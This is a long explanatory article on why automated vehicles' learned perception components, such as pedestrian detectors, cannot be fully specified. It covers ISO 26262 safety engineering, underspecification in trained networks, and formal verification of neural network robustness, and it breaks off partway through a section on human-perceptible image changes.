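# Why automated vehicles misperceive unfamiliar scenes, and why their learned perception cannot be fully specified

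## How an automated vehicle perceives the road, and what a specification is for

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which sensors and software do some or all of the driving. One part of the software, the perception component, turns camera images, laser measurements and radar echoes into a description of where the road runs, which objects are on it and what kind of object each one is. The vehicle steers and brakes according to this description, so errors in it matter. Perception is a learned component: engineers train it on large numbers of examples rather than program it with rules for what a pedestrian or a stop sign looks like. Its output for a scene unlike those examples can be hard to predict. Learned components also fit poorly into safety engineering, which ordinarily starts from a written statement of what each part must do.

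### Who is driving, and where

An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task without human supervision, at least under stated conditions. A driver assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE, defines the usual scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called ADS. At Level 2 the system controls both steering and speed, but the human is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only briefly and does not take over the driving.

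The levels depend on the role the design gives the human, whatever the human is actually doing. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of United Nations rules for Level 2 systems, makes the same division. It requires the driver to stay in control throughout because such a system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions. So when a driver assistance system misses a pedestrian, a human is supposed to be watching. An ADS has to manage every situation reasonably expected within its operating conditions without that help.

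Those conditions are the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which the developer intends the system to operate. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, a feature for motorway traffic jams and another for one particular neighbourhood in good weather. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) gives a much narrower example, automated valet parking, in which the vehicle drives itself only in parking areas and at no more than 30 km/h. The manufacturer must also name the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. An ODD limits where the vehicle goes without listing everything that may turn up there.

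### From the kerb to the brakes

Suppose an ADS is driving a car along a city street at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a person 40 metres ahead steps off the kerb. At constant speed the car would reach that point in just under three seconds.

Three kinds of sensor detect the person. Cameras record reflected light, including colour and fine detail, so the vehicle relies on them to read traffic lights and signs. Lidar sends out laser beams and builds a three-dimensional picture, the point cloud, from the reflections. Because it supplies its own light, it works in the dark. Radar does something similar with radio waves, in less detail, but copes better with rain, fog and snow. Waymo (2026), the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, combines all three on its newest vehicles, with 17-megapixel cameras and short-range lidars that measure distance to within centimetres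 near pedestrians and opening car doors. Radar measures speed along its own line of sight from the change in frequency of the echo. Somebody walking straight across the road has very little speed in that direction, so the vehicle has to work out sideways movement mostly by comparing positions over time. The statement in Waymo's earlier handbook, Waymo (2021), that radar gives a pedestrian's speed and trajectory instantly therefore needs qualification.

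The software then works in steps. Detection marks a region, usually a box, around an object. Classification gives the object a label such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a single network commonly does both. Tracking links an object's boxes across successive frames and estimates its velocity. If the system processes ten frames a second, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between frames, while the car covers 1.4 metres. Prediction estimates where the person will be over the next few seconds. It depends on the label, because a pedestrian at the kerb may keep walking but a signpost will stay where it is. Planning picks a path and a speed, in this case a stop, and the control software applies the brakes.

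The timing leaves a little slack. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 16 metres to stop. If the whole chain takes half a second, the car travels another 7 metres before braking and stops about 17 metres short of the person. If the detector misses the person for a further 1.3 seconds, or thirteen frames, the same braking no longer stops the car in time, even if the planner and the brakes work perfectly. Each step takes the previous step's output as given, so a pedestrian missing from the list of objects is also missing from the plan.

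### Systems trained end to end

Not every vehicle divides the work in this way. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo used many specialised models in its early years, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a traffic light changes, and later moved to fewer, larger ones. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further, towards "end-to-end" neural networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. In a purely end-to-end system, no step has to produce the label "pedestrian". Training adjusts the entire network according to how good the resulting driving is. The network may well form an internal representation of a pedestrian, but engineers don't put it there, and Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that such internal structure can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain the network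 on slightly different data.

Many real designs lie in between. The model in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) passes information between its parts as embeddings, long lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning, and the training signal passes through the whole model, as in an end-to-end system. But the model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, and separate onboard software checks each planned path before the car follows it. EMMA, a Waymo research model, plans paths directly from camera data but also produces a list of objects, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar, though Axios notes that the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. For safety engineering, the practical difference is whether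 the system produces a description of its surroundings that someone can compare with what was really there.

### Training a detector

A detector is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To create training examples, people draw a box around each pedestrian, car and cyclist in a very large set of images, often with the help of software, and label what each box contains. The network starts with more or less random weights and produces its own boxes and labels for the same images. A formula called the loss then calculates a single number for how much the network's boxes and labels differ from those in the training examples.

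For the label, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gave to the right answer. If a real pedestrian received a score of 0.9 for "pedestrian", the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. If the score was 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3, so a confident mistake costs roughly twenty times as much. Another term grows with the gap between the network's box and the labelled one. The training program then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

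w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss averaged over a batch of examples, and η is a small step size. After many rounds, the network's outputs agree with most of the labels, even though nobody has written down what a pedestrian is.

The loss measures errors only on the scenes in the training set. The same weights determine the output for all other scenes, and engineers estimate its accuracy by testing the detector on labelled images kept out of training. Salay and colleagues stress that this gives only a statistical estimate of the error rate, and that the rate on the road may differ. They add that training can produce a different network each time, even from identical data, so an earlier safety assessment does not automatically apply to the retrained version.

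In use, the detector gives each candidate object a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can be read as a probability only if engineers have checked that, for example, candidates scoring 0.9 are correct about nine times out of ten. Engineers also choose a threshold, and the software discards every candidate that scores below it. Suppose the person at the kerb emerges from behind a parked van and scores 0.35, 0.48 and 0.62 in three successive frames. With a threshold of 0.5, the person enters the list of objects in the third frame. With a threshold of 0.3, the person enters in the first frame, when the car is nearly 3 metres further back. But the lower threshold also lets in a litter bin that scores 0.4, and the car may brake hard for it with traffic close behind. If some bins score higher than some people, no threshold can accept every person and reject every bin.

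### The task and the component that approximates it

A little notation helps to keep apart what a detector ought to output and what it does output. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, write the perception task as a function

T : X → Y

where X is the set of possible sensor inputs and Y the set of possible descriptions, for instance all sets of labelled boxes. For an input x, T(x) is the correct description. The trained component is another function, C : X → Y, meant to approximate T. One input together with its output is a frame, and the component misperceives when C(x) ≠ T(x). It can leave out an object that is there (a missed detection, or false negative), report one that is not (a false detection, or false positive), or put a real object in the wrong place. Read strictly, the definition would count a box one pixel too wide as a misperception, so in practice engineers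 have to add a tolerance.

Engineers know the value of T only at the labelled examples, and only where the labels are right. Training brings C closer to T at those points. A specification, as the term is used here, states the correct output for every input the component may receive, which amounts to describing T over the whole of X.

How often C goes wrong also depends on where the vehicle drives. Salay and colleagues assign each frame a probability of being encountered while the ADS operates in its ODD, so the same detector can have a low error rate in one city and a higher rate in another. Errors also differ in how dangerous they are. A missed vehicle may lead to a crash if it is nearby but do no harm if it is far away, and it usually takes a run of misperceived frames to cause a bad manoeuvre. Salay and colleagues therefore describe dangerous errors as patterns over time, such as a stretch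 of driving in which at least 30% of frames contain a missed detection within 20 metres. In their main example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the ADS begins the turn because C misses the approaching vehicle for several frames in a row.

### What a specification does

The car industry's main standard for this kind of work is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, whose current edition was published in 2018. It uses the V-model as its reference process. Engineers work down the left arm of the V from general requirements to detailed ones, write the software at the bottom, and work up the right arm, testing increasingly large assemblies. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the steps down the left arm. Engineers start with hazards, which are states or events that could lead to a crash. For each hazard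 they set a safety goal and a grade from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous methods. They then refine the goal into functional requirements, technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements, which inherit the grade.

The table shows the example of the person at the kerb at each step down the left arm. The two middle requirements come from a published analysis of a pedestrian detector, cited by Salay and colleagues; the other rows are illustrative.

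| Step | In this scene | Check against the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car drives on while a person is crossing | |
| Safety goal | The car shall not hit a person who is crossing | Does reaching the goal remove the hazard? |
| Vehicle requirement | The car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing | Is stopping there enough to reach the goal? |
| Perception requirement | The detector shall place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position | Is 50 cm accurate enough for the car to stop correctly? |
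| Software | The detector itself | Does it stay within 50 cm? |

Each row serves as the specification for the row beneath it, so an engineer can trace a line of code back to the hazard it helps prevent. The collected reasoning and test results form the safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method also assumes that the system has separate parts. A pure end-to-end system has no detector to which the 50 cm requirement could apply.

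Verification means checking that a component meets its specification, while validation means checking that the finished system is safe in the world it is meant for. A component can pass verification even if the car that uses it fails validation. For example, a detector might place every pedestrian in its tests within 50 cm, as its specification requires. If the specification covers only people in full view, the car is still dangerous on streets where people step out from behind vans. "Validation" also has other meanings in this field. Machine-learning engineers call the labelled data with which they compare versions of a network a "validation set", and Waymo calls its on-board check of planned paths a "validation layer".

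ISO 26262 addresses only hazards that come from malfunctions, which limits its use for learned components. A detector that runs exactly as trained, on sound hardware, and still misses a person has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and newer standards exist for such cases. The more basic difficulty is that many of the software methods ISO 26262 recommends require a specification. Salay and Czarnecki judged which of these methods engineers could still apply to a component without one, counting the highly recommended methods double. About half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still applied, even assuming that people could read the component's inner workings. When a component had a specification but its workings were unreadable, as they largely are in a neural network, 97% of the testing methods still applied, compared with only 26% of the verification methods.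 The percentages depend on the judgement of two researchers, but the pattern makes sense, because testers need a right answer to compare results with and do not need to see how the component works.

A set of labelled images gives right answers only for those images, while a specification also covers cases that nobody has photographed. Engineers can write a specification for a brake controller. The 50 cm requirement contains an exact figure, but it also relies on the word "pedestrian", and Salay and Czarnecki doubt that anyone can give complete rules for what counts as one.

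## Why a pedestrian cannot be completely defined in advance

An ADS drives among people, so it has to sort what it senses into categories that people use, such as pedestrian, cyclist or police officer. These categories have no complete set of necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, no list of conditions is met by every pedestrian and only by pedestrians. Programmers therefore cannot write a full rule for recognising pedestrians, so engineers train a detector instead. Testers cannot fully verify the trained detector, because they have no full rule to check it against.

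A traffic code can settle whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and Salay and colleagues accept that engineers can completely state a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it to a hazard. The difficulty arises at the next level down, in specifying which arrays of pixels and laser points show a pedestrian.

The argument depends mostly on an empirical premise about human categories. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest. This evidence does not prove that no complete rule exists, and in 2017 Salay and colleagues wrote only that perception "may be inherently unspecifiable". The weaker claim is enough for safety engineering, because testers cannot use a rule that nobody has written down.

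### From an airbag to a pedestrian

The argument goes back to *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, a 2012 paper by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues. They worked for the certification company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch, and ISO 26262 had first appeared shortly before. The paper examines the knowledge that engineers rely on when they turn one level of requirements into the next. An airbag, for example, must open in an accident. No sensor measures "accident", so engineers substitute acceleration above a certain threshold. In a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened and the car crashed. The software had met its specification, which was complete but wrong in a small region around the threshold. Engineers could at least study that region in advance.

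Spanfelner and colleagues argue that recognising objects is a harder case. Nobody can describe all existing objects and their classes, so engineers have only samples, perhaps thousands of hours of labelled driving. The network learns which image patterns correspond to "obstacle" during training, after engineers have chosen the type of network. The left arm of the V-model therefore has a gap, because no chain of requirements connects the safety goals to the general-purpose learning program below them. Engineers can test that every artificial neuron computes correctly, but this doesn't show whether the car will brake for an obstacle. Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that classic verification is largely ineffective for the safety goals. They recommend statistical testing against an agreed rate of violations, which means accepting some residual risk.

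Its examples are airbags, cars and emergency braking. In 2017 Salay and colleagues added the pedestrian example and the premise about human categories. They also concluded that if rules cannot capture these categories, machine learning from examples may be the only way to build this part of the vehicle. A year later Salay and Czarnecki listed two obstacles to safety assurance, the lack of a specification and people's inability to read the inner workings of a neural network.

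They also proposed a check on whether driving needs human categories at all. Engineers should have to show that ordinary programming will not work before they use machine learning. The requirement "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" passes this test, since nobody can write a complete rule for recognising pedestrians. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" does not, in their view, because lidar, radar and conventional signal processing can handle it. A car that stops for every obstacle will also stop for pedestrians without having to identify them as such.

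This helps only up to a point, because the category still matters in some situations. Salay and Czarnecki themselves note that it matters when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles. It matters much more often for prediction, which depends on the label. "Obstacle" is also less clear-cut than it looks. Spanfelner and colleagues mention that an automotive radar may mistake a drinks can or a manhole cover for a car. A program can measure whether something is there, but whether to make an emergency stop for it in front of following traffic again depends on a human judgement about which kinds of things are worth stopping for.

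### Writing the rule and breaking it

Salay and Czarnecki propose that an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. They present this only as a sufficient condition that holds with high likelihood, and they name some exceptions, including a person in a wheelchair. An engineer might nevertheless adopt it as the full definition and repair it each time it fails.

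| What the car meets | Result under the rule | Repair | What the repair breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | Not a pedestrian, because not standing | Accept seated figures | Motorcyclists now count as pedestrians |
| Person carrying a mattress | Not a pedestrian, because only the legs show | Accept a pair of legs without the rest | Jeans on a market stall now count |
| Person in a dinosaur costume | Not a pedestrian, because the shape is wrong | Accept anything of human size that moves by itself | A deer now counts |
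| Mannequin on the pavement | Pedestrian | Reject figures that stay still | Someone waiting at the kerb no longer counts |
| Poster of a person on a bus | Pedestrian | Reject figures that lidar shows to be flat | The person behind the mattress disappears again |
| Reflection in a shop window | Pedestrian, in the wrong place | Reject figures that appear behind glass | Someone in a glass bus shelter no longer counts |

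Each repair is reasonable on its own, but the repairs conflict because some loosen the rule to include more real people while others tighten it to exclude things that aren't people. The engineer could keep adding exceptions to the exceptions, and the process might eventually end, but the engineer couldn't know that the last exception had been found. Some of these cases are ordinary. The woman killed by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was pushing a bicycle.

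Context helps with some of these cases. Salay and Czarnecki suggest excluding figures in shop windows, which rules out a mannequin indoors but not one on the pavement. They also propose that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. Salay and colleagues had set the limit at 9 feet the year before. Both limits are sensible, but a performer on tall stilts can exceed either.

Even a rule that survived all of this would be written in words like "leg", "torso" and "head". Salay and Czarnecki put their condition into formal logic, roughly as follows:

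Ped(I) holds if image I contains l, l′, a, a′, t and h such that Leg(l), Leg(l′), Arm(a), Arm(a′), Torso(t), Head(h), l ≠ l′, a ≠ a′, and the parts are connected

A program cannot apply this seemingly exact formula to an image until it has found the legs, and nobody has a complete rule for legs either, since they can be covered by a skirt or a wheelchair blanket, or replaced by prostheses. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. An engineer who defines a pedestrian by body parts still has to specify how to recognize those parts from pixels.

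### What a perfect definition would leave open

Even if somebody found a perfect definition of a pedestrian, engineers still could not list the inputs to which it has to apply. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than anything a car's camera records, can take about 10^7398 forms. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but nobody can say in advance which of the others a car will encounter.

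Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that engineers usually name the relevant objects by example (cars, bikes, pedestrians, wheelchairs and so on), and ask "when is the list sufficiently complete?" On a motorway, they note, engineers can name the typical objects with high confidence and still overlook a cyclist or pedestrian who is not allowed to be there. The list also changes over time, as it did when e-scooters arrived within a few years and when pedestrians began to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

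Engineers can neither define a pedestrian completely nor list every possible input. These are separate problems, but each makes the other worse. If engineers could list every input, people could label them all, and the labelled list would serve as a specification without anyone having to define a pedestrian. A narrow operational design domain (ODD) therefore helps by shortening the list, although the list is never complete.

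A specification of a safety-critical part should also separate the errors that matter from those that do not, and for perception this depends on what the car is doing. Marko and colleagues write that the component would ideally detect all the elements that affect control decisions, and only those. So nobody can finish the requirement by looking at the perception component alone. With the braking and reaction time assumed for the person at the kerb, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 10 metres from 30 km/h. A detector that first reports a person at 15 metres is therefore good enough at 30 km/h but too late at 50 km/h, even though its output and the definition of a pedestrian are the same in both cases.

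*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses a broader term, the semantic gap, for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. It traces the gap to three causes. The first is an open context, meaning surroundings that are too complex to describe at any given moment and that keep changing. The second is the complexity of the system itself, and the third is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. The inputs that cannot be listed correspond to the open context. The missing definition is a clear example of an intention that people share but cannot spell out. The dependence on the driving situation matters so much because the car now decides, moment by moment, which objects deserve attention, as the human driver used to do.

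Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the problem of the semantic gap. Engineers no longer have to write explicit rules for the intended behaviour, but they must show that the learned behaviour matches it. In one example, a network rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human, it rates the object as 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign. Showing beforehand that such an error will not happen is much harder than recognising it.

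### Why a training set is not a specification

Marko and colleagues call training data an "implicit specification", though they add that it is not mathematically precise. Salay and Czarnecki reject the idea that labelled images are a specification, because the images define the correct output only for the cases they show, and nothing guarantees that these cases are representative. Dangerous situations tend to be rare, so they often have the fewest examples. Successful training does not count as verification either, since a good fit to the training examples is expected anyway.

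A set of examples can leave a function's other values undetermined. Suppose a function equals 0, 1, 2 and 3 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both f(x) = x and g(x) = x + sin(πx) fit these examples, because the sine term is zero at every whole number. Checking more whole numbers would therefore not distinguish the two functions, even though at x = 0.5, f gives 0.5 and g gives 1.5.

Testing a network on held-out images shows whether it has merely memorised its training examples. But the held-out images usually come from the same collection as the training images and share its peculiarities, and very different networks can perform equally well on them too.

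*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data. (Spanfelner and colleagues used the word differently, for knowledge that engineers possess only as samples.) The paper's main image experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices during training. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's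 score on the ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

The copies also disagreed about individual pictures when D'Amour and colleagues compared them on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in varied settings. Two copies gave different answers for 51% of these images, compared with about 25% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. A medical example is closer to a carmaker fitting a new camera. The researchers trained ten copies of a network that screens for diabetic eye disease. Two of them had almost the same calibration (how well their confidence matched actual results) on the four types of camera used in training, but differed markedly on a fifth.

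The fall from 75.9% to 19.7% affected the whole group and was far larger than the differences between copies. D'Amour and colleagues also tested classifiers of single photographs, and a road detector may behave differently. But they did find differences between copies that a mismatch between training and use does not explain by itself. If a wrong clue works in the training data, as ink marks drawn by doctors around suspicious lesions did for one skin-cancer classifier, one would expect identically trained networks to go wrong in the same way. Here the copies were trained on the same data and still behaved differently, because nothing in the data favoured one copy over another.

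Suppose one pedestrian detector relies mostly on the outline of the head and shoulders, and another on the movement of the legs. In ordinary streets these two clues nearly always appear together, so the detectors get the same score. But if someone crosses the road behind a mattress that hides all but their legs, only the second detector reports a person. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formally defines the smallest test that can decide between two models that fit the data equally well. The mattress scene would be enough to distinguish these two detectors, but only if someone thought to test it.

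Later work has found differences between networks even without unusual images. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the training data, or the random switching-off of parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, every group averaged about 86% correct, with a standard deviation of no more than half a percentage point. They then took the networks that scored close to the best and counted the test images that at least two of them classified differently. This measure is strict because an image counts even if only one network differs from the rest. They concluded that such networks "are not interchangeable". Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks near the best score but more disagreement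 among them, so the number of good solutions is a poor guide to how much they differ.

This weakens a carmaker's evidence that a new version of a detector is better than the old one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines the problem in medical imaging. When its simulations add variation from random seeds to the usual statistical uncertainty, claiming that one model outperforms another requires stronger evidence. A small improvement after retraining may come from a lucky seed, and it does not show how the new version handles scenes missing from the test.

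### What the missing specification costs

Salay and Czarnecki used a simple formula for their weighted count of the ISO 26262 methods that remain usable. For each grade a, from A to D, they calculated

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where the sums run over all the methods m of one type, either verification or testing. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that grade and 2 if it highly recommends it. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use the method under the condition in question, and 0 if they cannot. Suppose there were only three methods, two highly recommended and one recommended, and engineers lost one of the highly recommended ones. The score would be (2 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. The published figures are averages over the four grades.

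| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot read the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The scores vary little between grades, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03, so the loss is about the same for a minor function as for a critical one.

Each row of the table removes only one resource, but a pedestrian detector built as a neural network usually lacks both a complete specification and readable workings. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination. If removing a second resource never makes a method usable again, the score can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, which is 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. Even these limits may be too generous, because the scores count methods that engineers can carry out whether or not they learn much from them,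 such as the neuron-by-neuron tests that Spanfelner and colleagues describe.

### Human drivers and human judges

Human drivers are licensed without a complete definition of a pedestrian, and their examiners don't have one either. A complete specification therefore cannot be a condition for driving acceptably, and an ADS without one might still be safer than people. The lack of a specification matters for how manufacturers demonstrate safety. When a human driver interpreted the scene, ISO 26262 had to cover parts such as brakes and steering, for which engineers can write requirements. Burton and colleagues point out that the manufacturer of an ADS must also show that the system correctly interprets situations that human drivers used to interpret.

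A driving test also works because examiners can assume some abilities without checking them. Someone who recognises pedestrians during a half-hour drive will almost certainly recognise one behind a mattress, having spent years among people and furniture. The same inference is weaker for a network. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had equal results on the ordinary test, but those results did not predict how well each copy would do on the pixelated images. Evidence for an ADS therefore has to cover more situations than a driving test does, or be of a different kind.

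The other objection is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one without any specification. Salay and Czarnecki accept this point. They write that all humans are experts on pedestrians, so someone inspecting a trained classifier could spot "bad logic" in it without a rule to consult. Labelling works for the same reason: a person shown the mattress, the mannequin and the bus poster can give the right answers at once.

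However, people can spot bad logic only if they can read it, and little of a neural network's logic is readable. Software that generates explanations afterwards only partly solves this problem. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) examines groups of similarly good models that predict actions in traffic scenes, and warns against treating any one explanation as the true reason for a prediction. Judging the outputs directly avoids this difficulty, but there are too many for people to check. At ten frames a second, one car produces 36,000 frames an hour, and nobody checks them as it drives.

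More fundamentally, people judge the cases they are shown. In the notation used earlier, they can supply T(x) for almost any scene x, which makes testing possible, but their answers for one set of scenes do not determine what the detector will do in the rest. Some of what people know about pedestrians holds for whole classes of scenes. For instance, a person is still a pedestrian when it starts to snow. Engineers can write such knowledge down as a partial specification.

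## What can be specified and formally checked

People know a good deal about how a pedestrian detector should behave, even though they cannot define a pedestrian. Brightening an image slightly does not change who is in it, and a person does not cease to exist between frames. A car has to detect people from further away than its stopping distance. These statements are partial specifications, which constrain a component's outputs only on some inputs or in some respects. They are the best reply to the argument that nobody can specify perception, because software can check many of them and prove a few.

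Many of these rules compare two of the detector's outputs with each other, so nobody has to supply the right answer. For example, the earlier functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + sin(πx) agree at every whole number. If engineers know only that the output must never fall as x rises, they can rule out g without knowing the correct value at 1.5, because g(1) = 1 and g(1.5) = 0.5. But many other wrong functions satisfy the rule.

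### Small changes to a known image

Researchers have put the most work into local robustness. A trained component C is locally robust at an image x, for a distance ε, if

C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value. These values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows each to rise or fall by up to eight steps, independently of the others. To a person the picture looks almost the same, so the correct description has not changed, and the rule works without a definition of anything in the picture. Distance can also mean the number of altered pixels, as in *FocusBranch* (2026). A detector's boxes may shift a little, so engineers need a looser condition for it, for instance that at least one box with the right label and enough confidence remains.

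Testing cannot establish this property because there are too many images to test. Even for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the neighbourhood at ε = 8/255 can contain 17^3072 images, about 10^3780. Instead of testing images one by one, a program called a verifier calculates with whole ranges of values.

A toy network takes one pixel as input, x = 0.5, with ε = 0.1, so x may lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two inner units, h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x). Its margin, the score for "pedestrian" minus the score for the next-best label, is m = 0.15 − h₁ − h₂, and the label cannot change while m is above zero. Each unit can reach 0.1, so the verifier first calculates that m is at least 0.15 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05. This bound is too loose to prove that the label stays the same, because it allows both units to reach 0.1 at once, which is impossible. The verifier therefore splits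 the range at 0.5. Since h₁ is zero in the lower half and h₂ is zero in the upper half, m is at least 0.05 across the whole range, which proves that the label cannot change.

Working out the ranges layer by layer is called bound propagation, and splitting them is called branch and bound. The best tools use tighter bounds than these simple intervals and run on graphics processors. They also search for a counterexample, an x′ in the neighbourhood that changes the output. However, every unit whose state remains uncertain can double the number of cases, so a verifier may run out of time before it finds an answer.

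### How large a network the tools can handle

Developers of verifiers compare their programs in a yearly competition. The largest network in both 2025 and 2026 was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives some 2026 results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

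| Network | Property to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 proved |
| Reduced YOLOv2 object detector, images of 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object | 66 of 72 proved, 6 undecided |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same label after changes of 1 to 15 in each pixel value | None of 45 proved, 36 refuted, 9 undecided |
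| Indoor object classifiers, 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 of 100 proved, 6 refuted, 1 undecided |

So a large network may still be verifiable, and a small one may fail verification because it lacks the property being checked. Two of the three traffic-sign networks recognise more than 95% of German test signs, yet the tool found a damaging alteration in most of the cases it tried. The object detector is the closest to a car's perception component, but its makers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one to make verification easier. One picture from a 17-megapixel camera of the kind Waymo uses has about 6,300 times as many pixels as the detector's input, though a car's software may shrink the picture first.

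Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. At ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5%.

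The verifiers have bugs themselves. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months mostly by having Claude write the code, gave none. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

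### Why the proofs stay close to the photographs

A neighbourhood of 10^3780 images is only about one part in 10^3618 of all possible images of that size, and ordinary events produce images outside it. Suppose a person in a dark coat stands in front of a pale wall. If the person's outline moves sideways by one pixel, the values along the edge may change by 150 steps, from 50 to 200, while the proof covers changes of at most eight. Snowfall changes the picture far more, and so does a mattress carried in front of the body. To get a guarantee for the mattress scene, engineers would first need a picture of it, and they could then label that picture and add it to the training set instead.

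The formula requires only that the output stay the same. If the detector misses the pedestrian in x, a verifier may prove that it misses the pedestrian throughout the neighbourhood. Engineers therefore have to combine the proof with a correct label for x.

Some of the competition's tasks replace arbitrary pixel changes with physical ones. For the indoor classifiers, the camera moves along its line of sight or turns slightly, typically by only a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. In another task, a second network draws a picture of a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings. The verifier has to show that the distance estimated from the picture stays close to the chosen distance. α,β-CROWN proved this in eight of 21 cases and refuted it in twelve. Such a proof covers a continuous range of distances, but only in scenes that the drawing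 network can produce.

Verification can establish much more when a network's inputs are physical quantities. The competition includes a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They take five numbers describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, so engineers can state rules for whole ranges of real encounters, and three tools settled all 186 cases. Engineers cannot state a similar rule for "person behind a mattress" because a camera image has no short list of coordinates that defines it.

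### Changes that people can see through

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) allows much larger changes. Its principle is that if a change to an image does not affect people's judgement, it should not affect the machine's either. To apply this principle, engineers have to find out how much an image can change before people's judgement is affected.

The researchers measure visual change on a scale from 0 to 1:

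Δ = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

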